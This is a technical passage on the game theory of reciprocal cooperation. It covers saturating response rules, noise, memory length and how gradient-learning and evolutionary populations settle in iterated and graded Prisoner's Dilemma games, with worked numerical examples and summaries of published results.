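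People also seem to leave little margin for a partner to give less than they do. In *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*, Van den Bergh and Dewitte had 57 students play a game in which they could donate up to ten coins a round, and the experimenters doubled each donated coin. The partner was a program that opened with six coins and then either matched the student's last donation or returned one coin fewer. Donations rose against the matching program and fell against the one that held back a coin. Holding back earned less, an average of 131 coins a game compared with 165 for matching. A program that always gave a tenth less than it received would have kept its advantage indefinitely against the clipped rule.

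### Learning on a flat curve

An S-shaped curve creates the same problem, even though it has no corners. A common choice is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), here with z = 10(x − 0.5). Its slope is 2.5 in the middle but only 0.07 at about 0.993, where two players who open above 0.5 settle. That is well below the break-even value of one third, so a partner does best by giving 0.83, which earns 2.06 points instead of 1.99.

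The curve also affects the player's own learning. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the parameters in z, and a small change in z changes the action y by y(1 − y) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at y = 0.5 but about 0.007 at y = 0.993, so the same reward signal moves the policy about 35 times more slowly. With hard clipping, the factor is zero once the action reaches a limit, and the player learns nothing from a round unless its random variation is large enough to move the action off the limit.

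Vanishing gradients slow movement away from cooperation and defection equally. An agent at 0.993 barely responds to the gain from giving less, and an agent at 0.007 barely responds to a partner who would reward it for giving more. Two simulated learners that stay at full cooperation for a long time may therefore be in equilibrium or just moving very slowly. Longer training can help tell these cases apart.

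Saturation can also make the response test misleading. If an experimenter varied the partner's action only between 0.85 and 1, a player with the clipped rule would give 1 every time and look like a player with a constant policy. To find the slope, the experimenter has to vary the partner's action over the whole range.

### A rule that is flat at one end only

Giordano, Bauso and Blanchini (2018), in *A Robust Saturated Strategy for N-Player Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed a saturating rule that keeps cooperation stable but makes mutual defection unstable. Their players don't observe anyone else's actions. Each player knows only its own average payoff so far, its payoff R when everyone cooperates and its payoff P when everyone defects. From these it computes a shortfall,

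s = (R − average payoff) / (R − P)

clipped at 0 and 1, and then cooperates at the level 1 − s^p. The exponent p is a whole number that Giordano and colleagues call patience, and it has nothing to do with the probability p of the reactive strategies.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, R is 2 and P is 0. A player who has averaged 1.5 points has a shortfall of 0.25 and cooperates at 0.75 if p = 1, at 0.94 if p = 2 and at 0.999 if p = 5. A player who has averaged only 0.2 points cooperates at 0.10, 0.19 and 0.41 for the same values of p. A patient player barely reduces its cooperation when the shortfall is small but, close to mutual defection, increases it sharply when its payoff improves slightly.

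The game runs in continuous time, and each average moves towards the player's current payoff. For two players with the same shortfall in the donation game, the equations reduce to

rate of change of s = −s + s^p

where one unit of time multiplies the length of the game by about 2.7, because new payoffs change a long average more slowly. If p = 1, the right-hand side is zero and the shortfall never changes, just as two strict tit-for-tat players stay wherever they open. If p is 2 or more, s^p is smaller than s, so the shortfall shrinks towards zero from any value below 1.

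Giordano and colleagues proved that full cooperation is locally stable, meaning that small departures from it die out, whenever p is at least 2. This holds for any number of players and any payoffs that satisfy their definition of the dilemma. The proof uses the flat part of the rule, near full cooperation, where a small shortfall produces an even smaller reduction in cooperation, so the average payoffs recover before retaliation can build up.

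At mutual defection the rule has to be steep instead. For two players with the same payoffs, a large enough p makes mutual defection unstable if T − P is greater than P − S, that is, if a lone cooperator helps the defector more than it hurts itself. In the donation game this condition is b > c, and any p of 2 or more is enough. Some Prisoner's Dilemmas don't meet the condition. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, for example, a lone cooperator loses 3 and the defector gains 2, so mutual defection stays locally stable however patient the players are. With more players or unequal payoffs, the condition depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of how each player's cooperation changes everyone's payoffs.

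In the two-player example with unequal payoffs, mutual defection becomes unstable only when p exceeds 2. With p = 1, cooperation was unstable and defection was stable. With p = 3, play reached full cooperation from every combination of averages that the game can produce.

Even when mutual defection is unstable, it has a "distrust region" around it, in which every player's average is at or below P. Every shortfall is then clipped at 1, so nobody cooperates and the averages converge to P. Two players in the donation game can't both fall below P through play, because every gift raises their combined payoff. They can still be stuck exactly at P if both have defected from the start, and a program would also get stuck if its initial averages were set too low.

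Escape from just outside this region can be slow. Suppose two players with p = 2 have a shortfall of 0.99 after 100 rounds. By the equation above, their shortfall does not fall to roughly 0.5 until about round 9,900. With p = 5, it reaches that level by about round 440.

Giordano and colleagues also considered S-shaped rules that are completely flat at both ends and found that they always make mutual defection locally stable. A small improvement in a player's average payoff produces almost no extra cooperation, so the improvement fades. Designers of learning agents often choose S-shaped outputs for convenience, and this result suggests that doing so can help trap the agents in defection. The result applies to rules based on average payoffs, but the clipped rule 1.5x − 0.25 has a stable endpoint at 0 for the same reason.

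### When steady defection pays

Giordano and colleagues call their strategy "good" if no player gains by switching from it to steady defection. They proved that it is good when the remaining players would be better off with universal defection than with any outcome in which someone defects. With two players, this only requires P > S. The steady defector pulls the other player's average down to P, the other player stops cooperating, and both end up with P instead of R. In a simulation of four radio transmitters with p = 5, each earned 1 under full cooperation. When one began taking more than its share of the channel, it gained at first, but all four eventually fell to 0.5.

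This result concerns long-run averages, and a player can still gain a lot temporarily by defecting. Suppose that two players with p = 2 have cooperated fully for 100 rounds in the donation game, so that each has 200 points, and one of them then defects for good. The other player keeps giving as long as its average is above zero, and its average reaches zero only when it has given away all 200 points. The defector receives 600 points over time, compared with 3 from a tit-for-tat player. In the first 100 rounds after it defects, it earns about 231 points, compared with 200 from continued cooperation, and its total stays ahead of what cooperation would have earned for about 146 rounds. The exponent changes how quickly the other player gives its points away, but not the total. A learner that discounts later rewards heavily enough would therefore choose to defect.

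Raising p enlarges the set of starting points that lead to cooperation, until it includes nearly every combination of averages between P and R. But as p grows without limit, the players become "numb" to defection, so Giordano and colleagues recommend a finite value.

The strategy shows that saturation and stable cooperation are compatible, but the players don't learn it. Giordano and colleagues chose the formula, all players use it with the same p, and each knows R and P in advance. They list players with different levels of patience as a topic for future work. The average also covers the entire game, so the strategy doesn't fit in a fixed memory window even though the player stores only one number. Its results do carry over between probabilities and graded actions when payoffs are linear, because the equations treat cooperation as a level between 0 and 1.

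### Errors on a bounded scale

Strict reciprocators have no way to correct an error. André and Day analysed two players who copy each other, one of whom makes a small random error in every round. The errors accumulate even though their average is zero. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, the pair's average level will typically have drifted by about 0.25 after 100 rounds. Adjustment rules slow the drift but don't stop it.

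The limits of the scale reduce cooperation between players who start at full cooperation, because errors at the maximum can only lower what they give. If errors in both directions are equally likely and players clip their actions at 0 and 1, the actions of strict reciprocators eventually range over the whole scale. Their long-run cooperation averages 0.5, however small the errors are, and each player earns an average of 1 point a round instead of the 2 points from full cooperation.

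Generosity counters this by shrinking every shortfall. Suppose each gift arrives 0.02 smaller than it was sent. Two strict players who open at 1 reach zero after 50 rounds. With two generous players of slope 0.75, the shortfall levels off at 0.02/(1 − 0.75) = 0.08. The clipped rule removes such losses, because it returns 1 for 0.98, but it handles large errors badly.

| Rule | Answers after a slip from 1 to 0.9 | Answers after a slip from 1 to 0.4 | A constant defector's long-run earnings per round |
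|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: x | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 |
| Generous: 0.25 + 0.75x | 0.93, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.55, 0.66, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clipped: 1.5x − 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.35, 0.28, 0.16 | 0 |

After the larger slip, one chain of answers between the two clipped players falls to zero while the other stays at 1, so they take turns exploiting each other until another large error occurs. The best rule therefore depends on the size of the errors and on how many defectors a player expects to meet. André and Day similarly conclude that only a curved rule can keep bringing a pair back to the best level, but that it does so by giving more than it receives from a partner who gives too little, which a determined defector can exploit.

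Cooperation can also withstand only a limited rate of errors. Wahl and Nowak found that cooperation can emerge in the noisy graded game only if b(1 − ε) > c, where ε is the error rate. With b = 3 and c = 1, the error rate must be below two thirds. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives a stricter limit for a two-action game in which players take turns: cooperative equilibria exist only if ε is below ½(1 − c/b), which is one third for the same b and c. Both limits fit the c/b threshold for the average slope. Errors that break the link between a gift and the response to it reduce a strict reciprocator's average slope from 1 to 1 − ε. Errors that swap cooperation and defection reverse the response, so the slope falls to 1 − 2ε.

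These are minimum conditions, and generosity may be harder to sustain in practice. In half the games in Van den Bergh and Dewitte's experiment, a message warned the students that the network might transmit some choices wrongly. No choice was altered, but the students were less willing to raise their donations after the warning, whether the partner matched them or held back a coin. According to the analysis, players should instead be more generous when they expect errors.

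Wahl and Nowak also doubt that cooperation lasts in the noisy game. Cooperators that can keep defectors out generally lose ground to even more cooperative strategies, which eventually give way to defectors. The result is either an endless cycle or a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) conclude more generally that graded cooperation is hard to maintain when players respond only to the partner's last investment. Very rare errors seem to do less harm in the two-action game, where *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* finds that almost all of its cooperative strategies remain approximate equilibria.

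## Mathematical analysis: what a longer memory window adds

A player who looks back over several rounds can tell a single slip from steady defection, but takes longer to respond fully to any one move. A longer window therefore changes both the player's resistance to errors and the partner's incentives.

### Averaging the last few rounds

Suppose that a player gives the average of what the partner gave in the last m rounds. With m = 1, this is graded tit-for-tat. With a longer window, a unit that the partner gives now raises the player's gift by 1/m in each of the next m rounds, so giving it pays only if

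(b/m)(δ + δ² + … + δ^m) > c

Without discounting, the left side equals b for every m, because the partner eventually gets the whole unit back. With discounting, the later portions are worth less. For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.5, the left side is 1.5 for m = 1, 1.125 for m = 2 and 0.875 for m = 3, so the partner no longer has a reason to give once the window reaches three rounds. With δ = 0.9, the partner has a reason to give for windows of up to 25 rounds.

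In exchange, averaging softens the response to errors. If a cooperating partner slips once from 1 to 0.4, tit-for-tat plays 0.4 in the next round, while a three-round average plays 0.8 in each of the next three rounds. When both players average over the last m rounds, a single slip of size e permanently lowers their average cooperation by e/(m + 1).

| Rounds averaged | Return on one unit, δ = 0.5 | Return on one unit, δ = 0.9 | Lasting loss of cooperation per player after a slip of 0.6 |
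|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 2.57 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.44 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.21 | 0.10 |

Averaging over a longer memory window never fully repairs the damage, because the long-run slope is still 1. It also lets a constant defector collect more before the player stops giving.

A longer window also allows steep responses in the two-action game. For example, a player might cooperate if the partner cooperated in at least two of the last three rounds. If the partner cooperates at random with probability y, this player cooperates with probability 3y² − 2y³, which has a slope of 1.5 at y = 0.5. As with the clipped rule, the steepness lets a partner defect a little without losing any cooperation. A partner who defects in every third round still receives cooperation every time, and earns 2.33 points a round instead of the 2 from always cooperating.

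### A fixed partner with a short memory

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a partner with a fixed, shorter-memory strategy. Any strategy the longer-memory player uses can be replaced by one with the partner's shorter memory without changing either player's long-run score.

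For example, a player facing tit-for-tat who wants to defect in exactly every fourth round has to remember more than one round. This player cooperates and defects equally often after mutual cooperation, and always cooperates after any other outcome. A memory-one player can therefore toss a coin after mutual cooperation and cooperate otherwise. The defections then come at irregular intervals, but each outcome occurs as often as before, and the player still earns 1.5 points a round. The general proof replaces any longer-memory strategy in the same way. This works because the short-memory partner responds only to recent play, so older history acts only as a complicated source of randomness in the long-memory player's moves.

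Press and Dyson proved this for games with two actions, but the averaging argument doesn't depend on the number of actions. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) proves a stronger version for one-round reactive strategies with any finite number of actions. It applies to additive games, in which each player's move contributes separately to the payoffs, as in the donation game. Against such a strategy, a player can ignore history and still get the same long-run payoff, as long as it chooses each action as often as it otherwise would.

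Longer memory can still be useful despite the theorem, because the equivalent short strategy depends on the partner. The coin toss that works against tit-for-tat may be wrong against another partner. Press and Dyson note that the player has to play or simulate a long game first to find the right probabilities. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) provides evidence that limited memory puts memory-one strategies at a disadvantage when they face several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform them.

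The theorem also doesn't cover two players with long memories. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) makes this point about populations, where a long-memory player's payoff against other long-memory players may depend on its memory. In self-play, both agents have the same window and both keep changing, so neither is the fixed partner with a shorter memory that the theorem requires.

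### Cooperative equilibria with two and three rounds

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* analyzes reactive strategies that use the partner's last n moves, in the two-action game without discounting. It identifies the strategies that always cooperate with a partner who cooperated in all n moves and that give no partner a reason to deviate.

Checking directly whether a player can gain by deviating would mean comparing infinitely many deviations. The paper proves that if a strategy responds only to the other player's last n moves, that player gains nothing by randomising or by looking at anything except its own last n moves. This leaves 16 strategies to check for n = 2 and at most 256 for n = 3, and each eventually repeats a short sequence of moves.

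For n = 2, the only sequences that matter in the donation game are steady defection and strict alternation. CD denotes a partner who cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round, and DC denotes the reverse. Over two rounds, an alternating partner loses c once and expects to receive b times the sum of the probabilities of cooperation after CD and after DC. Its net payoff must not exceed the 2(b − c) it would earn by cooperating twice, so the two probabilities can average at most 1 − c/(2b), which is 0.83 when b = 3 and c = 1. After two defections, the probability of cooperation can be at most 1 − c/b, or 0.67 for the same values.

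Tit-for-tat meets both conditions, but tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, fails the first. It cooperates after both CD and DC, so a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 2.5 points a round.

For n = 3, five sequences matter:

| Sequence a partner might repeat | Histories it produces | Highest average probability of cooperation | With b = 3, c = 1 |
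|---|---|---|---|
| CD | CDC, DCD | 1 − c/(2b) | 0.83 |
| CCD | CCD, CDC, DCC | 1 − c/(3b) | 0.89 |
| CDD | CDD, DCD, DDC | 1 − 2c/(3b) | 0.78 |
| CCDD | CCD, CDD, DCC, DDC | 1 − c/(2b) | 0.83 |
| D | DDD | 1 − c/b | 0.67 |

In every row, the limit is 1 minus c/b times the share of defections in the sequence. Strategies that only count the partner's defections follow the same pattern for any n, cooperating with probability at most 1 − kc/(nb) after k defections. Plotted against the partner's average cooperation, this limit has a slope of c/b, the same break-even value as with one round of memory. A longer window lets a player spread the response over more rounds, but the total response has to be just as large.

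This condition also applies to graded actions if payoffs are linear and the player's response changes linearly with the partner's average gift. The complete lists for n = 2 and n = 3 hold only when there are two actions, and even then the general Prisoner's Dilemma requires further conditions.

Lesigang and colleagues allow more actions but only one round of memory. They build on an earlier proof that some best reply to a strategy with one-round memory repeats a single action forever, so testing for equilibrium requires only one check per action. Suppose players can give 0, 0.5 or 1, with b = 3 and c = 1. A strategy that answers 1 with 1 is then a cooperative equilibrium if it gives at most 0.83 on average after 0.5, and at most 0.67 after 0. These limits are the same as for n = 2 in the two-action game, where defecting in one of two rounds corresponds to giving 0.5 in one round here.

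The extra level also adds new equilibria, including one type in which both players always give 0.5. Lesigang and colleagues found one type for every non-empty set of actions that the players might use with each other, so three levels give seven types. In their simulations of social learning, the types that used few actions were more likely to emerge and tended to be more stable.

### Which strategies spread

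The simulations in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* start from a population of 100 unconditional defectors and repeatedly introduce a mutant with random cooperation probabilities. In 20 runs for each setting, the most successful strategies were consistent with the equilibrium conditions. Cooperation was high only when such strategies evolved, and it rose with memory length. The increase was much smaller for strategies that only count defections, so the timing of moves matters in practice.

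The evolved two-round strategies were also less forgiving of a defection in the last round than of one two rounds ago, although the equilibrium conditions are the same for both. This is because a random mutant never cooperates with a probability of exactly 1 after full cooperation, only with about 0.99, and among these imperfect strategies, those that punish immediately are more resilient.

One possible reason memory helps is that cooperative equilibria take up more of the strategy space, relative to equilibria of mutual defection, as n grows, so a random search is more likely to land near one. But some of the most capable strategies become harder to find. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) considers "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind and never earn less than their partner. These strategies need at least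 two rounds of memory, and they become so rare as memory lengthens that random mutation would practically never produce the sophisticated ones. The same paper cites studies of two learning players that predict a "memory dilemma", in which simpler and less cooperative strategies invade cooperative ones with long memories.

Remembering one's own last move can matter as much as remembering more of the partner's moves. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) studied both kinds of strategy in populations of 100 players who made errors in 1% of their moves. When players could use only deterministic reactive strategies, tit-for-tat invaded defectors. Unconditional cooperators then replaced tit-for-tat because errors didn't draw them into retaliation, and defectors returned. The population consisted of defectors 62% of the time.

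Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common deterministic memory-one strategy when the cost of cooperation was low, at 26% compared with 11% for constant defection. Under strong selection, its share could reach almost 100%. It is more stable because unconditional cooperators can't easily replace it and open the way for defectors. It loses this stability once the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b exceeds one half, since a constant defector exploits it in every other round.

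Baek and colleagues also let players cooperate with any probability. Under weak selection, the most favoured reactive strategy was generous only for c/b below about 0.25, while a version of win-stay, lose-shift was the most favoured memory-one strategy up to about 0.45. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, c/b is about 0.33, so selection favours a fully cooperative strategy only if players remember their own last move. This result doesn't carry over directly to graded actions, because win-stay, lose-shift has no exact counterpart there.

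Baek and colleagues didn't test longer windows. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, studied them in the two-action game, with players who imitate successful neighbours on a network. They calculated how large b/c must be for players to cooperate more than half of the time. On a network where b/c must exceed 10 in a one-shot game, their formulas give a threshold of 3.4 for deterministic reactive strategies and 1.9 for deterministic memory-one strategies, if the game never ends and nobody errs. Longer windows lower the threshold further.

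Shorter windows do better, however, when the game is likely to end soon, as in the averaging example. Memory-one strategies did better than reactive ones when errors were rare and worse when errors were common. For deterministic reactive strategies with one round of memory, any errors removed the advantage of repetition.

### Two players who learn in turn

Two learning agents adapt to each other instead of to a population. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) analysed an idealised version of this, in which the players take turns learning the best memory-one strategy against the other's current strategy. They looked for deterministic strategies that both players could use such that neither player could do better by switching. Of the 16 candidates, only three qualify over a range of discount factors: constant defection,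 win-stay lose-shift, and Grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-tat is generally not an equilibrium because it isn't the best reply to itself. In the donation game with δ above c/b, the first learner answers it with unconditional cooperation, as the Q-learner did in the earlier example. The second learner answers that with unconditional defection, and in the third round of learning the first defects too. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if δ equals c/b, when its partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

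This result is consistent with the previous analysis, in which tit-for-tat was a cooperative equilibrium, because Usui and Ueda apply a stricter test. They require the best action after every possible outcome of the last round, including outcomes that never occur between two cooperators. This test suits agents that explore, because exploration produces those outcomes. The argument against tit-for-tat also applies to graded actions with linear payoffs. The list of three equilibria is proved only for two actions, and it leaves out strategies that randomise, such as generous tit-for-tat.

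Usui and Ueda checked their theory with Q-learners facing fixed opponents. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the learner adopted win-stay, lose-shift when δ was 0.9 and constant defection when δ was 0.2, as predicted. Against Grim, it learned Grim even at δ = 0.2, although defection would have earned a higher payoff. One defection ended cooperation for good, so the learner had only one chance to update its estimate of the value of defecting against a cooperator. When Grim made errors in 1% of its moves, cooperation could resume, and the learner learned to defect.

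Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium*, extended the analysis to two rounds. There are 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies, so Ueda derived a condition that every equilibrium must satisfy and worked out three examples instead of checking them all. For b = 3 and c = 1, the formulas in the two papers give these thresholds:

| Strategy | Cooperates if | Discount factor needed |
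|---|---|---|
| Constant defection | Never | Any |
| Grim | Both cooperated in the last round | Above 0.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both made the same move in the last round | Above 0.50 |
| Delayed Grim | Both cooperated two rounds ago | Above 0.58 |
| Delayed win-stay, lose-shift | Both made the same move two rounds ago | Above 0.71 |
| All-or-None | Both made the same move in each of the last two rounds | Above 0.37 |

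Delaying punishment raises the threshold, because players give less weight to later losses. All-or-None requires less patience than win-stay, lose-shift because it follows a defection with two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. A second round of memory can therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on whether the player uses it to delay punishment or to prolong it.

Ueda also proved a version of Press and Dyson's result for learners who discount the future. Against an opponent with a shorter memory window, a learner finds the same best strategy as it would with a window of the opponent's length. Every equilibrium between short-memory learners therefore remains an equilibrium when both get a longer memory. Constant defection is one of these equilibria, so extra memory can add cooperative outcomes but can't rule out mutual defection.

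### Remembering payoffs

Besides remembering moves, a player needs to remember payoffs to judge whether a strategy is successful. Evolutionary models often let players remember one round of moves but compare strategies by their exact average payoffs over all rounds and partners.

*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) examines players who compare only their payoffs from the last round. Suppose that games are long and a constant defector enters a large population of generous tit-for-tat players, who cooperate after a defection with probability q. With a benefit b = 3 and a cost c = 1, the other players earn 2 points in the last round. The defector earns 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so under strong selection others tend to copy it if q is above one half. If players compare average payoffs instead, they tend to copy it only if q is above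 1 − c/b, or two thirds. A larger benefit raises the second threshold but leaves the first at one half, because the comparison of single payoffs depends only on which is larger.

In simulations with b/c = 3, players cooperated 37% of the time when they compared only their last payoffs, and 52% when they compared average payoffs. With b/c = 10, the figures were 51% and 98%. Remembering just two payoffs, from one partner or from two, brought cooperation close to the level reached with full averages.

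A reinforcement learner with a one-round window doesn't necessarily have this handicap, because it can base its estimates on rewards from many rounds. The handicap Glynatsi and colleagues found also depends on having only two actions. Once play has settled, a graded generous player gives a constant defector exactly q every round, so the defector's last payoff equals its long-run average of 3q. Comparing last payoffs then gives the same limit as comparing averages, q = 2/3.

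## Proofs about where selfish learning leads

The response rules analysed so far came from a designer, random mutation or a search through complete strategies. A reinforcement learner usually starts with an arbitrary rule and changes it in small steps, each chosen to raise its own payoff. For reactive strategies, the algebra of slopes and intercepts gives the direction of these steps. The outcome depends on whether a learner has one partner or many, and on how much the learners differ.

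### The direction of a selfish step

In a long game against one partner with slope k₂, each extra unit that a learner gives changes its payoff by b·k₂ − c, so an adjustment that makes the learner more cooperative pays only if k₂ is above c/b. A gradient learner changes all its adjustable numbers at once, each in proportion to its effect on the payoff. For a learner with slope k₁ that adjusts p and q, the probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected, Wolfe and Plotkin derive formulas that simplify to

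change in p ∝ (b·k₂ − c) · y / (1 − k₁k₂)

change in q ∝ (b·k₂ − c) · (1 − y) / (1 − k₁k₂)

Here y is the partner's long-run rate of cooperation. It appears in the first line because p matters only after the partner cooperates, and 1 − y appears in the second because q matters only after the partner defects.

Two learners both start with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, with b = 3 and c = 1. Their slopes are 0.1, so the common factor is 3 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.7, and both learners lower p and q. Each cooperates in 22% of rounds, so q falls 3.5 times as fast as p and the slopes get steeper. But when q reaches 0, p is about 0.27, so each slope is still below the one third at which the other player's cooperation would break even. By then neither player cooperates at all.

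The two formulas also show when a learner moves towards tit-for-tat, which has p = 1 and q = 0. It gets closer only if it cooperates more than a partner whose slope is below c/b, or less than a partner whose slope is above c/b. Two learners with identical rules always cooperate equally, so small gradient steps can make them more or less cooperative but never bring them closer to tit-for-tat.

All of this applies to graded actions with linear payoffs, where p becomes the amount a player gives after full cooperation and q becomes the amount they give after no cooperation.

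### Pairs that settle into exploitation

Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed two learners of almost this kind. Both players adjust p and q along the payoff gradient, but each probability changes more slowly as it nears 0 or 1, because the player then rarely tries the less likely move. Fujimoto and Kaneko asked whether one player could end up permanently exploiting the other even though both have the same payoffs and learn in the same way.

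Where selfish learning leads depends on the sign of T − R − P + S. In the donation game this sum is zero, because defecting saves the cost c whatever the partner does. When the sum is zero or negative, the only stable outcomes are full cooperation and full defection. Learning can also stop in between, when both slopes equal the break-even value, but a small disturbance restarts it. The starting point determines which stable outcome a pair reaches. If a pair reaches full cooperation from one starting point, it also does so when one player starts closer to tit-for-tat, with a higher p or a lower q.

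When the sum is positive, as with Axelrod's payoffs (5 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 1), defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. A whole range of intermediate outcomes then becomes stable, and in almost all of them one player cooperates more than the other and earns less. Fujimoto and Kaneko's equations give this example for Axelrod's payoffs:

| | p | q | Share of rounds in which the player cooperates | Points per round |
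|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting player | 0.53 | 0.10 | 40% | 3.12 |
| Exploited player | 0.98 | 0.51 | 70% | 1.62 |

The exploiting player earns more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. The exploited player earns far less than 3, but more than the 1 point from mutual defection. It is already playing its best reply, because if it gave less, it would lose more points to retaliation than it saved. Both players reciprocate, with slopes of 0.42 and 0.47, so an experimenter who tested only whether each player's cooperation rises with the partner's would miss the exploitation.

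Small differences at the start can change who exploits whom. Fujimoto and Kaneko ran the learning process with R raised to 3.25, one player starting at p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and the other starting at p = 0.9 with different values of q:

| Other player's initial q | Course of learning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both become steadily more cooperative | Full cooperation |
| 0.25 | The other player becomes too generous, and the strict player starts to defect | The strict player exploits the other |
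| 0.65 | The strict player exploits the other, who then punishes until both cooperate | Full cooperation |
| 0.70 | The other player's punishment goes further and forces the strict player to give unconditionally | The other player exploits the strict one |

These results apply only to pairs of learners. They carry over to graded actions if payoffs interpolate between the four outcomes of the two-action game, as in Verhoeff's version, because Fujimoto and Kaneko's learners then respond to each other along the same straight lines. In the linear donation game, this kind of stable exploitation can't occur with either two actions or graded ones.

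### A population of 2,500 learners

A learner with many partners follows the average of its gradients against all of them. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 such learners with random starting values of p and q. At each step, every learner played a long game against every other learner and against itself, and then all took one gradient step at the same time. The benefit was 1 and the cost 0.5, so the break-even slope was 0.5. Both probabilities had to stay between 0.001 and 0.999.

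The simulation compared two populations that differed in their agents' learning rates, which determine how far an agent moves for a given gradient. In one, every agent had a rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.39. The population with equal rates ended in constant defection, where everyone earns almost nothing. The population with varied rates ended close to generous tit-for-tat, with p near 1, q near 0.5 and almost the full payoff from mutual cooperation.

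Both populations began with a collapse in q, which Wolfe and Plotkin call forgiveness. In a random population the average slope is zero, far below 0.5, and they calculated that every possible strategy then gains by lowering both p and q. The direction of learning changes as cooperation disappears, because partners who almost never cooperate give a learner hardly any reason to change p. Against constant defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p.

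An agent that learns slowly is still near its starting point when the direction of learning changes. If it is then at p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, it cooperates more than its partners and their slopes are shallow, so by the rule above it moves towards tit-for-tat. It ends close to tit-for-tat, with p still about 0.9 and q near 0. A fast learner with the same start has already lost much of its p when the direction changes.

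### The phase that decides the outcome

After the collapse, every agent has the lowest possible q and the agents differ only in p, which now nearly equals their slope. Wolfe and Plotkin found that the spread of slopes at this point determines the outcome. The varied-rate population still reached generous tit-for-tat when they gave it equal, low learning rates from then on, and the equal-rate population still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates. The equal-rate population had the higher average p at this point, but it had lost the agents with the highest values.

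Their first theorem explains why the highest values matter so much. Against a partner with slope s, the incentive of an agent with slope k to raise p is proportional to

(b·s − c)(1 + s) / (1 − ks)²

This is positive if s is above c/b and negative if s is below it. For an agent with slope 0, the denominator is 1, so its incentive is the population average of (b·s − c)(1 + s). If that average is positive, the incentive is also positive for every other agent, because an agent with a steeper slope gives more weight to partners with steep slopes. All agents then raise p, which raises the average further, and the population reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps, provided q stays at its minimum.

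A similar condition guarantees defection. It replaces the denominator with the value that makes each partner's contribution most favourable to cooperation. If the average is still negative, every agent lowers p until all always defect. Both conditions hold for any mixture of learning rates.

Suppose some agents have slope 0.9 and the rest have slope 0, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. The condition for tit-for-tat then requires at least 40% of the agents to have slope 0.9, and the condition for defection requires fewer than 0.7%. The theorem doesn't cover the cases in between. Both simulated populations started this phase meeting neither condition. The equal-rate population met the condition for defection by step 1,900, but the varied-rate population left the phase without ever meeting the condition for tit-for-tat.

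It moved on because q doesn't stay at its minimum. Once every slope is above c/b, partners reward cooperation so well that agents also gain by being more forgiving. The agents nearest tit-for-tat start to raise q before the last defectors begin to move. By step 5,800, all agents had the maximum p, and their q averaged 0.41. The theorem's result about tit-for-tat therefore describes a simplified process, but its result about defection holds without the restriction.

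Selfish gradient learning can take a population through tit-for-tat, but the population doesn't stay there, because a slope of 1 makes cooperation so profitable for the partners that they raise their own forgiveness. Similarly, a Q-learner learns to cooperate unconditionally when its partner always plays tit-for-tat.

### How secure generous tit-for-tat is

Wolfe and Plotkin's second theorem shows that once all agents have the maximum p, they can stop changing in only one state, where every agent has the same q and a slope of exactly c/b. In any other state, at least one agent gains by changing q. A slope of c/b makes every agent an equaliser, whose partners can't change their own payoffs, so no agent can gain by changing q.

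For the same reason, this outcome does poorly on the defector test. Learners in this state cooperate with one another and respond to what others do, but they don't make defection less profitable than cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, the corresponding graded rule is 2/3 + x/3, and a constant defector earns 2 points a round against it, as much as a full cooperator.

The simulated population approached the resting point slowly. When average forgiveness nears the critical level, a few very forgiving agents learn to defect with little loss, and the others respond by forgiving less. At step 25,000, a single agent with p = 0.68 was still exploiting the rest. Wolfe and Plotkin continued the run for 10 billion more updates, using a weighted sample of 125 agents and learning rates 100 times as high. By the end, that agent's p had risen to 0.999 and the whole sample was very close to generous tit-for-tat.

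The resting point is also unstable, and moving even one agent can upset it. If all agents become slightly more forgiving, their slopes fall just below c/b, cooperating no longer raises their payoffs, and everyone starts to lower both p and q. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that such a population never returns if all agents share the same learning rate, that rate is not too large, and they all start from the same displaced strategy. In a simulation, raising everyone's q by one millionth was enough to send an equal-rate population back to minimal forgiveness and so, by the first theorem, to defection. After the same change, a varied-rate population left generous tit-for-tat for a while but came back, again because its slow learners kept a high p.

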